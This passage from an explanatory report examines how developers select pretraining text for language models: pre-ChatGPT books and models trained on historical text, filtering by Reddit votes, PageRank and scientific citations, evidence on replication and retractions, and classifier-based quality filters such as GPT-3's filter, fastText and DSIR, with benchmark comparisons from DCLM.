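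A developer could try to fill the gap with a few trusted newer sources, such as an encyclopedia. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) provides some evidence on how well that might work. The researchers hid a character's name in passages from 12,916 books and asked commercial models to supply it. About half of the books were in Books3, a pirated collection that many developers are thought to have used. Books from some years were much more likely to be in Books3 than others, and the researchers used this accidental variation to separate the effect of inclusion from that of a book's other qualities. Inclusion raised accuracy by 21% to 23% for OpenAI's models and by 7% to 9% for Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama model. The effect was much larger for less popular books, presumably because other texts repeat the content of popular ones. By the same logic, an encyclopedia would restore knowledge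 of the famous events of 2016 to 2022, but not the obscure details.

A 2022 cutoff therefore looks like the better choice for a developer who mainly wants to avoid the output of language models. A 2015 cutoff removes a little more machine text, much of it translation, but also loses a lot of knowledge.

### How many books it would take

The Harvard collection averages about 246,000 tokens per volume. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on over 15 trillion tokens, according to Jia and Nagaraj. To build a set that size from books alone, a developer would need

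$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}{246{,}000} \approx 61 \text{ million volumes.}$$

At the cleaned version's average of about 221,000 tokens per book, the number of books needed rises to 68 million. Harvard's 242 billion tokens would supply 1.6% of the set. An Associated Press story quoted in infoDOCKET's *AI chatbots need more books to learn from* (2025) calls them "just a drop" of what the most advanced systems consume.

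HathiTrust, a shared digital library that holds scans from Harvard and many other institutions, is far larger. The HathiTrust Research Center offers word counts and similar data for 17.1 million of its volumes. At Harvard's average number of tokens per volume, these would contain about 4.2 trillion tokens, slightly more than DCLM's filtered web set. But that figure includes different libraries' copies of the same edition, as well as books still in copyright, whose full text developers cannot simply download.

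Stricter selection shrinks the supply quickly. Luo and colleagues kept only English books from before 1914 with OCR scores above 92, which left 53 billion tokens from the Harvard collection, less than a quarter of the total (their tokenizer counts slightly differently). Newspapers, journals, patents and court cases add to the supply. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. The Boston Public Library has helped release 1.47 million newspaper pages from 1795 to 1930, about as many pages as 4,000 Harvard volumes, though a newspaper page usually holds more text.

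Developers can also train on the same text more than once, as Luo and colleagues did with about 2.6 passes through their corpus. But repetition adds no new facts, and Kocur found that using a larger model helped about twice as much as a second pass through the data. Old books can be a valuable part of a large training set, but there are far too few of them to replace the web.

### Buying and scanning printed books

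Most books published between 1931 and 2022 are still in copyright, and many are not on the open web. Companies have responded by buying printed copies. Court records made public in 2025 showed that Anthropic had bought millions of books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the originals (Sataua, 2026, *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam or phishing'*). Cutting off the binding lets the pages go through a high-speed scanner. An Anthropic spokesperson told Sataua that the company buys books through regular commercial markets and that none of its data programs acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books.

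Amazon does the same kind of scanning at a warehouse in Las Vegas. Reporters for 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* hid a tracking device in a rare book they suspected an AI company would buy, and followed it there. Employees said their whole job was to receive huge shipments of books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages, which destroys the books.

Other reports are less certain. ISBNdb, which sells book data, advertised a service to find between 1,000 and a million printed books for AI developers. After 404 Media reported on the offer in July 2026, ISBNdb took the page down. The company called the offer a "test of market interest" and said it had never bought, scanned or sold a book, for AI training or anything else. Sataua also describes an email to Dutch booksellers from a company called 2077AI, which wanted prices for 3,001 titles and shipping to China. Most were academic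 books from 2020 and 2021. Those dates would suit a buyer who wanted the newest expert writing from before ChatGPT, but the email did not mention AI, and 2077AI did not answer questions about its purpose.

Works published before January 1, 1931 are out of copyright in the United States (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Cargnelutti and colleagues used HathiTrust's rights database to identify public-domain volumes, and warn that some may still be in copyright in other countries. For newer books, a federal judge ruled in a case against Anthropic that training on legally purchased copies was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The parties later settled the case, including claims that Anthropic had downloaded books from pirate libraries. Buying a book therefore puts a developer in a much stronger legal position than pirating it, but the law is not settled,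 since the ruling does not bind other US courts or apply in other countries.

### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models entirely on historical text, and their work shows what such data can teach. Most wanted a model without hindsight, since a modern model that plays a Victorian still has information about the world wars. Fittschen, Li and colleagues found in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* that models trained from scratch on dated text respect historical divisions better than modern models given further training on it. Similar models exist in other languages, including Kocur's models, which write Polish from before 1919, and the classical Chinese model presented in *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which has an 1840 cutoff.

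The largest of the English models is talkie, which Levine and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a filtered web dataset, with the same design and amount of computing. The two did similarly well on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The team suspects that scanning errors and the choice of subjects in old books explain some of the rest.

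Talkie can write a little Python, a programming language from 1991, if the prompt contains example programs. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. It had 100 attempts at each problem, and its other correct programs were also one-liners or small changes to the examples.

Luo and colleagues compared several of these models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, on which guessing scores about 25%. ARC-Easy has grade-school science questions, and HellaSwag has questions about the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They also tested the conversational versions of the historical models on events from before each model's cutoff. An answer counted only if it gave the correct year and some information not in the question.

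| Model | Training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | Past events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-1900 | to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 32% | 6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 36% | 6% |
| Talkie | to 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 50% | 35% |
| GPT-2 XL | to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 49% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | to 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 66% | – |

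Talkie needed eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL to get slightly better scores. Part of the gap comes from the style of the test. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some HellaSwag questions in older prose, about hearths instead of kitchens, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen's fell from 66% to 54%.

The date cutoffs mostly keep later knowledge out of the models. Kocur measured how surprising text was to his models in bits per byte, which is the loss in base 2 divided by the length of the text in bytes. For his largest model, words from after 1918 scored about 3.1 bits per byte higher than words from the period, a gap that modern Polish models did not show. In Luo and colleagues' recall test, no model correctly described more than 1% of the events after its cutoff, even when it didn't have to get the year right. But the test misses some leaks. Levine and colleagues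 report that talkie has some information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany.

Models trained on old text also learn outdated ideas. When asked to define "coach", TypewriterLM described a covered vehicle drawn by two horses, and its definition of "matches" left out the kind that people strike. *GPT-1905*, trained on English text up to 1905, has material on Lorentz's theory of the electron but nothing on special relativity. Kocur warns that his models reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic statements. Historians may find these useful as evidence of what people wrote, but the developer of a general assistant would have to remove or counteract them.

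Modern ideas can also enter a model after pretraining. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers while training talkie to hold a conversation, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles after this stage. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an example answer only if its words came from a single pre-1913 passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "thou". They still could not rule out that newer social values had leaked into the model. Such values are harder to spot than a wrong date, because someone has to ask a question that reveals them and then judge the reply.

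## Choosing text by citations, links and votes

Citations, links and votes are easy to count and, unlike library records, show how readers reacted to a text. But the people who left them weren't trying to select training data. A scientist may cite a paper to attack it, a blogger may link to a shop, and a Reddit user may vote for a joke. A developer who filters by these signals is hoping that text which attracts them is also good for training.

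### Reddit votes

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the pages in WebText, the training dataset for GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that much of Common Crawl was unintelligible and that filtering a whole crawl by hand would have been extremely expensive. They also wanted to avoid an earlier team's approach of picking pages that resembled a particular test. They therefore collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes), which they took as a sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

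Three points is a low threshold, because a new Reddit post starts with one point from its own author. The rule produced 45 million links. After removing duplicates, Wikipedia pages and some junk, the team had just over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the cleaning also removed pages that were not in English. Assuming four characters per token, WebText had about 10 billion tokens, roughly 1/380 as many as DCLM's filtered set.

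GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight language-modeling tests. But Radford and colleagues did not report training the same model on unfiltered web text, so the records do not show how much filtering by votes contributed.

The votes came from a narrow group. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. They also examined OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText, and found that 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian were the two largest sources.

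Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested votes more directly in *DataComp-LM*, the paper that introduced DCLM. They trained quality classifiers on different reference sets, used each to filter the same pool, and trained a model on each result. Their main score is average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. The model scored 34.7 when the reference set was OpenWebText2, a newer collection of pages linked from Reddit, and 41.0 when it combined sample instructions and answers with popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. People on that forum vote for something close to what a developer wants, whereas Reddit users elsewhere may upvote a post for almost any reason. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the forum posts, though, because the same reference set included the sample instructions and answers.

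### Web links

Links are a much larger source of endorsements than votes, since almost every web page has some. The classic way to count them is PageRank, which Google's founders developed for ranking search results. It imagines a reader who follows a random link on each page with probability $d$, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time that this reader spends on it in the long run:

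$$PR(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{q \to p}\frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of pages, the sum covers every page $q$ that links to $p$, and $L(q)$ is the number of links on $q$. A link therefore counts for more if it comes from a page with a high rank and few other links.

PageRank worked well for search, but Li and colleagues found that filtering by it made training data worse. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens each. Keeping only the top 20% of documents by PageRank gave a score of 26.1, compared with 27.5 without that filter and 30.2 for the best filter tested. The average over all 53 tasks also fell, from 14.6 to 12.9. They tested only one PageRank threshold in this comparison and did little to measure how much scores vary between training runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but there is no sign of a gain.

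A likely reason is that people link to pages they want others to visit, many of which contain little worth reading. A login page, online shop or download site can attract thousands of links, while a teacher's clear explanation of long division on a personal site may attract only a few.

### Pages that Wikipedia cites

Wikipedia editors are supposed to support claims with reliable published sources, so a Wikipedia reference is, at least in intention, the most closely tied to truth of the four kinds of endorsement.

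In 2023, Meta used Wikipedia's references to filter the web pages for its first LLaMA model. It trained a simple classifier to distinguish them from random web pages and discarded pages that the classifier did not recognize as references. Most of the pages that passed only resembled ones an editor had chosen, so an unreliable site could get through by looking like a newspaper.

Wikipedia editors' choices also have biases. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies of which scientific papers Wikipedia articles cite. These studies found that biology, medicine and famous journals such as *Nature* and *Science* dominate the citations, and that editors under-cite women and authors from outside the English-speaking world.

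### Counting citations

The simplest way to select scientific papers is to keep those with more than some number of citations. This favors old papers, which have had longer to collect them, and fields where authors write long reference lists. The usual correction divides a paper's citations $c$ by the average for papers from the same field $f$ and year $y$:

$$r = \frac{c}{\bar{c}_{f,y}}.$$

Suppose a 2012 cancer paper has 90 citations, where the average for its field and year is 60, and a 2023 number theory paper has 6, where the average is 2. The cancer paper has far more citations, but dividing each count by its average gives corrected scores of 1.5 for the cancer paper and 3 for the number theory paper.

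A few famous papers can raise the average citation count, so a developer may prefer to rank papers by citations within each field and year and keep the top tenth. This method treats all fields as equally deserving. For instance, it would keep a tenth of the research on homeopathy, because homeopaths also cite one another.

The most-cited tenth of scientific papers would be a small training set. If scientists have published about 100 million papers averaging 10,000 tokens each (both round guesses), the whole literature comes to a trillion tokens and the most-cited tenth to 100 billion. That is less than half the size of the Harvard book collection and under 1% of what Meta used for Llama 3. Many of the papers are also behind paywalls. At the same average length, the 1.59 million papers that Shi and colleagues counted as cited on Wikipedia would supply only about 16 billion tokens.

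### Whether highly cited findings hold up

A small collection might be worth having if its contents were unusually reliable. One way to check reliability is replication, in which other researchers repeat a study with new data. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compares citation counts for 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate, drawn from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year.

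The gap persisted after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read later papers that cited the failed findings, and only 12% acknowledged the failure. Training data drawn from this literature would therefore contain about seven citations that don't mention the failure for every one that does.

Experts who bet on the replications beforehand predicted the results fairly well, and the papers they doubted also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals apply lower standards to more interesting findings, which attract citations. They acknowledge that they cannot test this explanation with their data.

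Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, found no relationship between citation counts and replication success. Of the 190 replication attempts they collected, which partly overlap with the other sample, 80 succeeded. The evidence favored a model without citations, by about 75 to 1, over one that included them. They also cite research linking citation counts to factors that have little to do with quality, such as the length of a paper's title and the size of its author's social network.

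It is therefore doubtful that highly cited papers are less reliable in general, but neither study gives a developer reason to think they are more reliable. Both studies cover only the social and behavioral sciences, and mostly established journals, so they cannot show whether citations help separate serious physics from papers in fake journals.

If citations don't predict whether findings replicate, a field's most-cited papers are about as reliable as the rest. In the social sciences, that reliability appears to be low. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and succeeded for 49% of the papers. A failed replication does not prove that the original was wrong, since the second study may differ in an important way. But the typical effect also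 shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

Citations also cannot help with unpublished studies. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, it roughly estimates these shares as 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. Much of the missing evidence is in experiments that found nothing and never reached a journal.

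Human judgment can be a better guide to reliability than citation counts. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), two groups of human forecasters predicted replication results with 76% and 78% accuracy, while three automated methods were not consistently effective.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers because of error or misconduct. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite evidence that a retraction substantially reduces new citations, but it does not stop them, and a paper's total never goes down. The 1998 paper that falsely linked the MMR vaccine to autism has more than a thousand citations. Choosing papers by raw citation count means treating all of these as endorsements, although many come from authors explaining what was wrong with the paper.

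Wikipedia editors are slow to remove or flag citations of retracted papers. Shi and colleagues found 1,181 such citations in the English edition. Editors had added about half of them before the retraction, and another 20% afterwards without a warning in the text. Both kinds lasted a median of 3.7 years before someone removed them or added a warning. Corrections took longer for papers with more academic citations, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

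Language models seem to learn little about retractions from their training data. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, showed three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention on social media. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the web. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognized 18% as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 recognized 16%, and DeepSeek R1 recognized 12%. All three missed the same 125 papers. They wrongly reported a retraction in about 0.1% of their answers on more than 34,000 other papers.

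The models often gave wrong reasons for correct answers. For a retracted paper on superconductivity, Gemma 3 gave fabricated data as the reason, but the journal's notice was about the origin of the materials and how the authors had measured and processed the results. The models also could not identify bad papers by reading them. When Thelwall asked about errors in ordinary published articles, Gemma 3 reported "clear errors" in at least 97% of the articles from each journal.

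*Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea, 2025) describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT 4o-mini evaluated 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problems. Newer models that search the web can look up a paper's status, so these results are a poor guide to current chatbots. The results are more informative about pretraining, because they test what models retain from the text alone.

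Developers can handle retractions fairly easily because the Retraction Watch database lists retracted papers by their standard identifiers. They can match these against a collection and delete or label the papers. Labels seem to work. Thelwall's larger set accidentally included three papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", and models given the full text answered correctly in eight of nine attempts.

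But this removes very little. Chauhan puts the database at well over 50,000 entries, about one paper in 2,000 if there are 100 million in all. Findings that would fail to replicate are far more common, and there is no comparable list of them because nobody has tried to replicate most studies.

### New work and false endorsements

Papers gain citations slowly because other scientists have to read them, do their own work and get it through review, which often takes more than a year. If a developer requires 100 citations, a paper that gains 20 a year will qualify after five years. A collection built in 2026 under that rule would have few papers from after 2021. It would also have few machine-written papers, but only because it had few recent papers of any kind.

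Correcting citation counts for age lets new papers in, but it makes their scores depend on very few citations. If papers from last month average 0.1 citations, a single citation puts a paper at ten times the average, and that citation may come from the author's own next paper.

Small citation counts are also easy to fake. Authors have long agreed to cite one another, and some reviewers press authors to cite the reviewers' own work. Language models make this much easier. Someone could generate 20 papers that each cite the other 19 and post them as preprints. If a citation index counted them, every paper would have 19 citations, which is 9.5 times the average in a field where papers average 2. Counting only citations from reviewed journals would make this harder, but citations would take longer to accumulate.

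Honest authors can weaken the signal too if they let a language model choose their references. A citation then no longer shows that a scientist read the work and found it relevant, and the cited work may not exist. Chauhan describes a 2026 audit of surgical information in which about a third of the worst models' references were invented or could not be verified.

People can manipulate both votes and links. The Reddit users whose votes shaped WebText did not know that they were choosing training data, but the method is now public, so anyone who wants a text to reach future models has a reason to buy votes for it. Website owners have bought and traded links for decades to improve their search rankings.

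### Where endorsement helps

Citations, links and votes are better for excluding worthless text than for ranking what remains. Very few people link to gibberish, and even a low threshold, such as three points on Reddit, removes most automatically generated spam that nobody has read.

Links may also help to avoid machine-written text. Visokay and colleagues found that it is much rarer on the web's most central sites than on sites with few good links. The PageRank test could not have shown this benefit, because DCLM's pool contains only pages collected before 2023. A link-based filter might do better on a crawl from 2026, though nobody appears to have published that test.

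Sources that people have already selected are most useful when the other data is poor. Li and colleagues replaced a third of a web dataset with text from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. For C4, an older and lightly filtered web dataset, this raised the average benchmark score from 23.7 to 25.9. For DCLM's own dataset, which a good classifier had already filtered, it lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9. These scores only measure usefulness for benchmarks, and a developer may still want the extra sources for their known authorship or their facts.

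Citations are also a reasonable guide to which ideas scientists discuss, though not to which ones are right. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a supply that can run out. Many experiments seemed to support it until a large study across many laboratories found little evidence for the effect. A model that answers questions about psychology needs both the famous papers and that study. A developer could use citation counts to find the famous papers, then add replications and critical reviews regardless of how often they were cited.

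## Classifiers that look for text resembling a trusted collection

There are too few old books, cited papers and popular links to fill a training set of trillions of tokens, but developers can use them to train a classifier that finds similar pages on the web. The language model may never train on the trusted text itself.

### From examples to a filtered pool

A developer starts with equal numbers of positive examples from the reference set and negative examples sampled at random from the pool. For DCLM, Li and colleagues used 200,000 of each. Nobody checks the negatives, so some of them are good documents.

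A program then turns each document into numbers, called features. The simplest features are counts of words and of pairs of neighboring words, so "the cat sat" has three words and two pairs. Because there are millions of possible pairs, the program often assigns each word or pair to one of a fixed number of buckets and counts how many land in each. Unrelated phrases sometimes share a bucket, which adds a little noise.

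The classifier learns a weight $w_j$ for each feature. In logistic regression, the usual method, a document with counts $z_j$ gets the score

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j z_j)}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights and the constant $b$ until positives score close to 1 and negatives close to 0. A phrase more common in the reference set, perhaps "for example", tends to get a positive weight, and "add to cart" probably gets a negative one.

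Finally, the classifier scores the pool, and the developer keeps the documents with the highest scores. A developer who wants the top 10% can estimate the cutoff from a scored sample, as Nait Saada and colleagues do, instead of sorting the whole pool.

The classifier is trained to tell pool documents from reference documents, but the developer wants to use it to find pool documents that resemble the reference set. A classifier that never made a mistake would be useless as a filter, because it would reject every document in the pool. The method works only if some pool documents are hard to tell apart from the reference set because they share qualities the developer cares about. About 90% of Wikipedia articles have a section called "See also" or "References", so Li and colleagues deleted those titles before using Wikipedia as a reference set. Otherwise the classifier could have learned to look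 for the titles and ignored the rest of the article.

### GPT-3's filter

The best-known early version is the filter that OpenAI built for GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The classifier was a logistic regression on bucketed word counts. Its positive examples came from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of online books, and its negative examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl.

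Brown and colleagues did not use a fixed cutoff. For each document, they drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small values and occasionally a large one, and kept the document if the number was greater than $1 - s$. With the software function and the setting they used ($\alpha = 9$), the chance of keeping a document works out to

$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-9}.$$

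A document that scores 1 is always kept. The chance of being kept is 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and 1 in 512 at 0. They wanted to take mostly high scorers while still including some documents unlike anything in the reference set, and they chose $\alpha$ to match the scores the classifier gave to WebText.

The filter cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues then added the trusted sources themselves and sampled them more often than their size would suggest. Wikipedia made up 3% of GPT-3's training text. Training made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but covered less than half of the filtered crawl. They report that filtering lowered the loss on a range of text samples, but they did not train a second GPT-3 without the filter to compare benchmark scores.

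OpenAI did not release the classifier, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the description. Their copy correctly sorted 91.7% of unseen documents into reference text and crawl text. Always answering "crawl" would have been right about 69% of the time.

### fastText

Most later filters of this kind use fastText, a small open-source classifier. It learns a list of numbers for each word or pair of words, averages the lists over the document, and applies a simple classifier to the average. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, used fastText to imitate GPT-3's filter, with OpenWebText2 as the only reference set. It used GPT-3's random rule but set $\alpha$ to 3 to get enough text for the dataset. This kept 24% of documents, whereas GPT-3's setting would have kept 6%. With $\alpha$ at 3, even a document that scores 0 has a one-in-eight chance of being kept.

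The main advantage of fastText is speed. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model and its training data, reports that fastText scored about 8,880 documents a second, compared with 96.5 for a classifier based on BERT, a small neural language model. At those rates, one copy of fastText would need about nine months to score DCLM's 200 billion documents, and one copy of the BERT classifier would need 66 years.

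But a fast classifier may need many more examples. In the Turkish project, fastText was trained on about 6,000 documents that a large language model had rated from 0 to 5, and it matched the rating only 54% of the time. BERT matched it 71% of the time. The developers therefore used BERT to produce about 480,000 keep-or-discard labels and trained a new fastText model on those. The new model matched BERT's labels on 94% of documents in a new batch, though a keep-or-discard label is also easier to match than a six-point rating.

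Both kinds of classifier ignore most of what makes a text good. Shuffling the sentences of an essay would leave nearly all of its words and word pairs the same, so fastText would give it nearly the same score. Adding "not" to a medical claim could reverse its meaning and barely change the score.

### What an ideal classifier measures

Suppose a classifier had unlimited examples and could use any feature of a document. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability of drawing document $x$ from the reference set, and $p_{\text{pool}}(x)$ the probability of drawing it from the pool. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the classifier's average loss on $x$ is proportional to

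$$-p_{\text{ref}}(x)\log s - p_{\text{pool}}(x)\log(1-s).$$

The first term penalizes a low score when $x$ is a positive, and the second penalizes a high score when it is a negative. The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to $s$ is zero, which means $p_{\text{ref}}(x)/s = p_{\text{pool}}(x)/(1-s)$. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{pool}}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{r(x)+1}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}.$$

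The score always rises with $r$, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. As Nait Saada and colleagues point out, an ideal classifier therefore ranks documents by how much more common they are in the reference set than in the pool, not just by how common they are in the reference set.

Take two documents, with probabilities that are far too large to be realistic but easy to work with:

| | Probability in reference set | Probability in pool | Ratio | Score |
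|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Document B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.91 |

Document A is four times as likely as document B to appear in the reference set, but B gets the higher score because it is much rarer than A in the pool. If A is a typical news story and B is a clear explanation of a chemical reaction, the classifier scores the explanation higher, even if the reference set is mostly news. This is one reason the selected text can differ from the reference set.

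The same formula shows why good documents among the negatives do less harm than one might expect. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the pool is just like the reference set and the rest is junk. Then

$$\frac{1}{r(x)} = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\frac{p_{\text{junk}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

The good documents among the negatives lower the highest possible score, but the ranking is the same as if every negative had been junk. So a developer who keeps the top-scoring 10% is unaffected, at least in the ideal case, but one who uses a fixed cutoff such as 0.9 may keep fewer documents.

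### Perplexity filtering and importance resampling

Perplexity filtering uses the reference set without negative examples. A developer trains a small language model on the reference set, measures how well it predicts each document in the pool, and keeps those with low perplexity. CCNet, a widely used pipeline, does this with a model of five-word sequences trained on Wikipedia. The ranking depends only on $p_{\text{ref}}$, so document A now ranks above document B if they are equally long.

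This method can favor dull text, because dull text is easy to predict. A page that repeats one sentence 50 times has very low perplexity. Some developers therefore keep only documents in a middle range of perplexity, according to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021).

Importance resampling uses the likelihood ratio as a sampling weight instead of ranking documents by it. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called DSIR. DSIR sorts words and word pairs into 10,000 buckets and estimates how often each bucket comes up in the reference set and in the pool. To weight a document, it multiplies the ratios of these frequencies across all the document's words and word pairs. It then draws documents at random, with chances proportional to their weights.

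In a pool of 100,000 documents with the probabilities above, there would be 2,000 copies of A and 100 of B. The copies of A have a total weight of 2,000 × 2 = 4,000, and those of B have 100 × 10 = 1,000. A small sample would therefore contain about four copies of A for each copy of B, just as the reference set does. A classifier with a cutoff at a ratio of 5 would keep every B and no A. In general, the sample resembles the reference set because

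$$p_{\text{pool}}(x) \times \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{pool}}(x)} = p_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

A developer who already has a classifier can get the same weights from its scores, since $s/(1-s) = r$.

DSIR needs little compute. It selected 100 million documents from *The Pile* in 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores. But multiplying ratios makes it sensitive to document length. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) notes that most words in a typical pool document slightly lower its weight, so the method favors short documents. Averaging over the words instead of multiplying reduces this bias.

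Xie and colleagues compared these methods by training small BERT-style models on selections from *The Pile*, with Wikipedia and books as the reference set. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the average scores were 82.3 for DSIR, 81.5 for a classifier with a plain cutoff, 80.3 for random selection, and 79.9 for the same classifier with GPT-3's random rule. That rule seems to have let in too much low-scoring text, and it guarantees nothing about the selected text. Xie and colleagues also suspect that it did badly because part of *The Pile* had already been through a similar filter.

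Sampling instead of taking the top DSIR weights improved the score by 0.9 points, probably because it kept more variety. However, Nait Saada and colleagues found that with newer models that generate text, importance sampling produced models that were better at predicting the reference set, but filtering with a classifier and a cutoff produced models that did better on benchmarks. Resampling is therefore probably the better choice for getting more text like a particular collection, and a cutoff for getting high benchmark scores.

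### Comparing the filters

DCLM provides the broadest comparison, because Li and colleagues applied each filter to the same pool and trained the same kind of 1.4-billion-parameter model on each filtered dataset. The scores are on the 22-task scale described earlier.

| Filter | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic deduplication | removes documents with nearly the same meaning as another | 27.1 |
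| Classifier on BGE embeddings | judges features computed by a neural network | 27.2 |
| No model-based filter | keeps whatever passed the simple rules and deduplication | 27.5 |
| AskLLM | asks a language model whether a document is suitable | 28.6 |
| Perplexity filtering | keeps text that a small model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | keeps text on which a small model is confident | 29.2 |
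| fastText | judges words and word pairs | 30.2 |

Surprisingly, fastText performed best, although it is among the simplest methods in the table. Ranking sites by links did worse than using no filter.

Differences of about half a point between neighboring rows could be due to chance, since Li and colleagues report scores of 31.1 and 31.7 for DCLM's filtered data in two separate experiments at this scale. The methods also used different reference sets. The perplexity filter's small model was trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, while fastText used the best of several reference sets. With the same examples, perplexity filtering might have come closer to fastText's score, or even exceeded it.

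Other evidence suggests that neural features can beat fastText. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, filtered web text in Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish. They gave the same examples to fastText and to a small neural network that used features from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. Across many tasks, models trained on the neural network's selections had an average rank of 4.4 (lower is better), compared with 7.2 for fastText's selections and 8.7 for unfiltered text.

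The better features take more computation. Computing them for 20 languages took about 4,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, and scoring five languages then took about 60 hours of ordinary processor time. FastText needs only ordinary processors, so it remains a sensible choice for a developer with little money or a very large pool of text to filter.

### Comparing the reference sets

In DCLM's experiments, changing the reference set mattered more than changing the method. Li and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on each of four reference sets, kept the highest-scoring 10% of documents each time, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. They also report a model trained with the same settings on text that no classifier had filtered. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%.

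| Reference set | 22-task score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Explain Like I'm Five | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4% |
| GPT-3-style mix of Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Only the winning reference set beat using no classifier on the 22 tasks. Filtering for pages that resemble Wikipedia lowered the score by 2.6 points. With better training settings, the winning filter's advantage over no classifier grew from 2.7 points to 4.4, and its MMLU score rose to 38.3%, compared with 25.5% for unfiltered text.

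An earlier experiment had also cast doubt on OpenWebText2. Gao used it as the reference set for filtering Common Crawl at six levels of strictness, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text from each level. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Gao suggests that because the classifier score only approximates quality, filtering too strictly favors pages that share superficial features with the reference set. Strict filtering also removed text resembling books and medical abstracts, which are rare among pages linked from Reddit.

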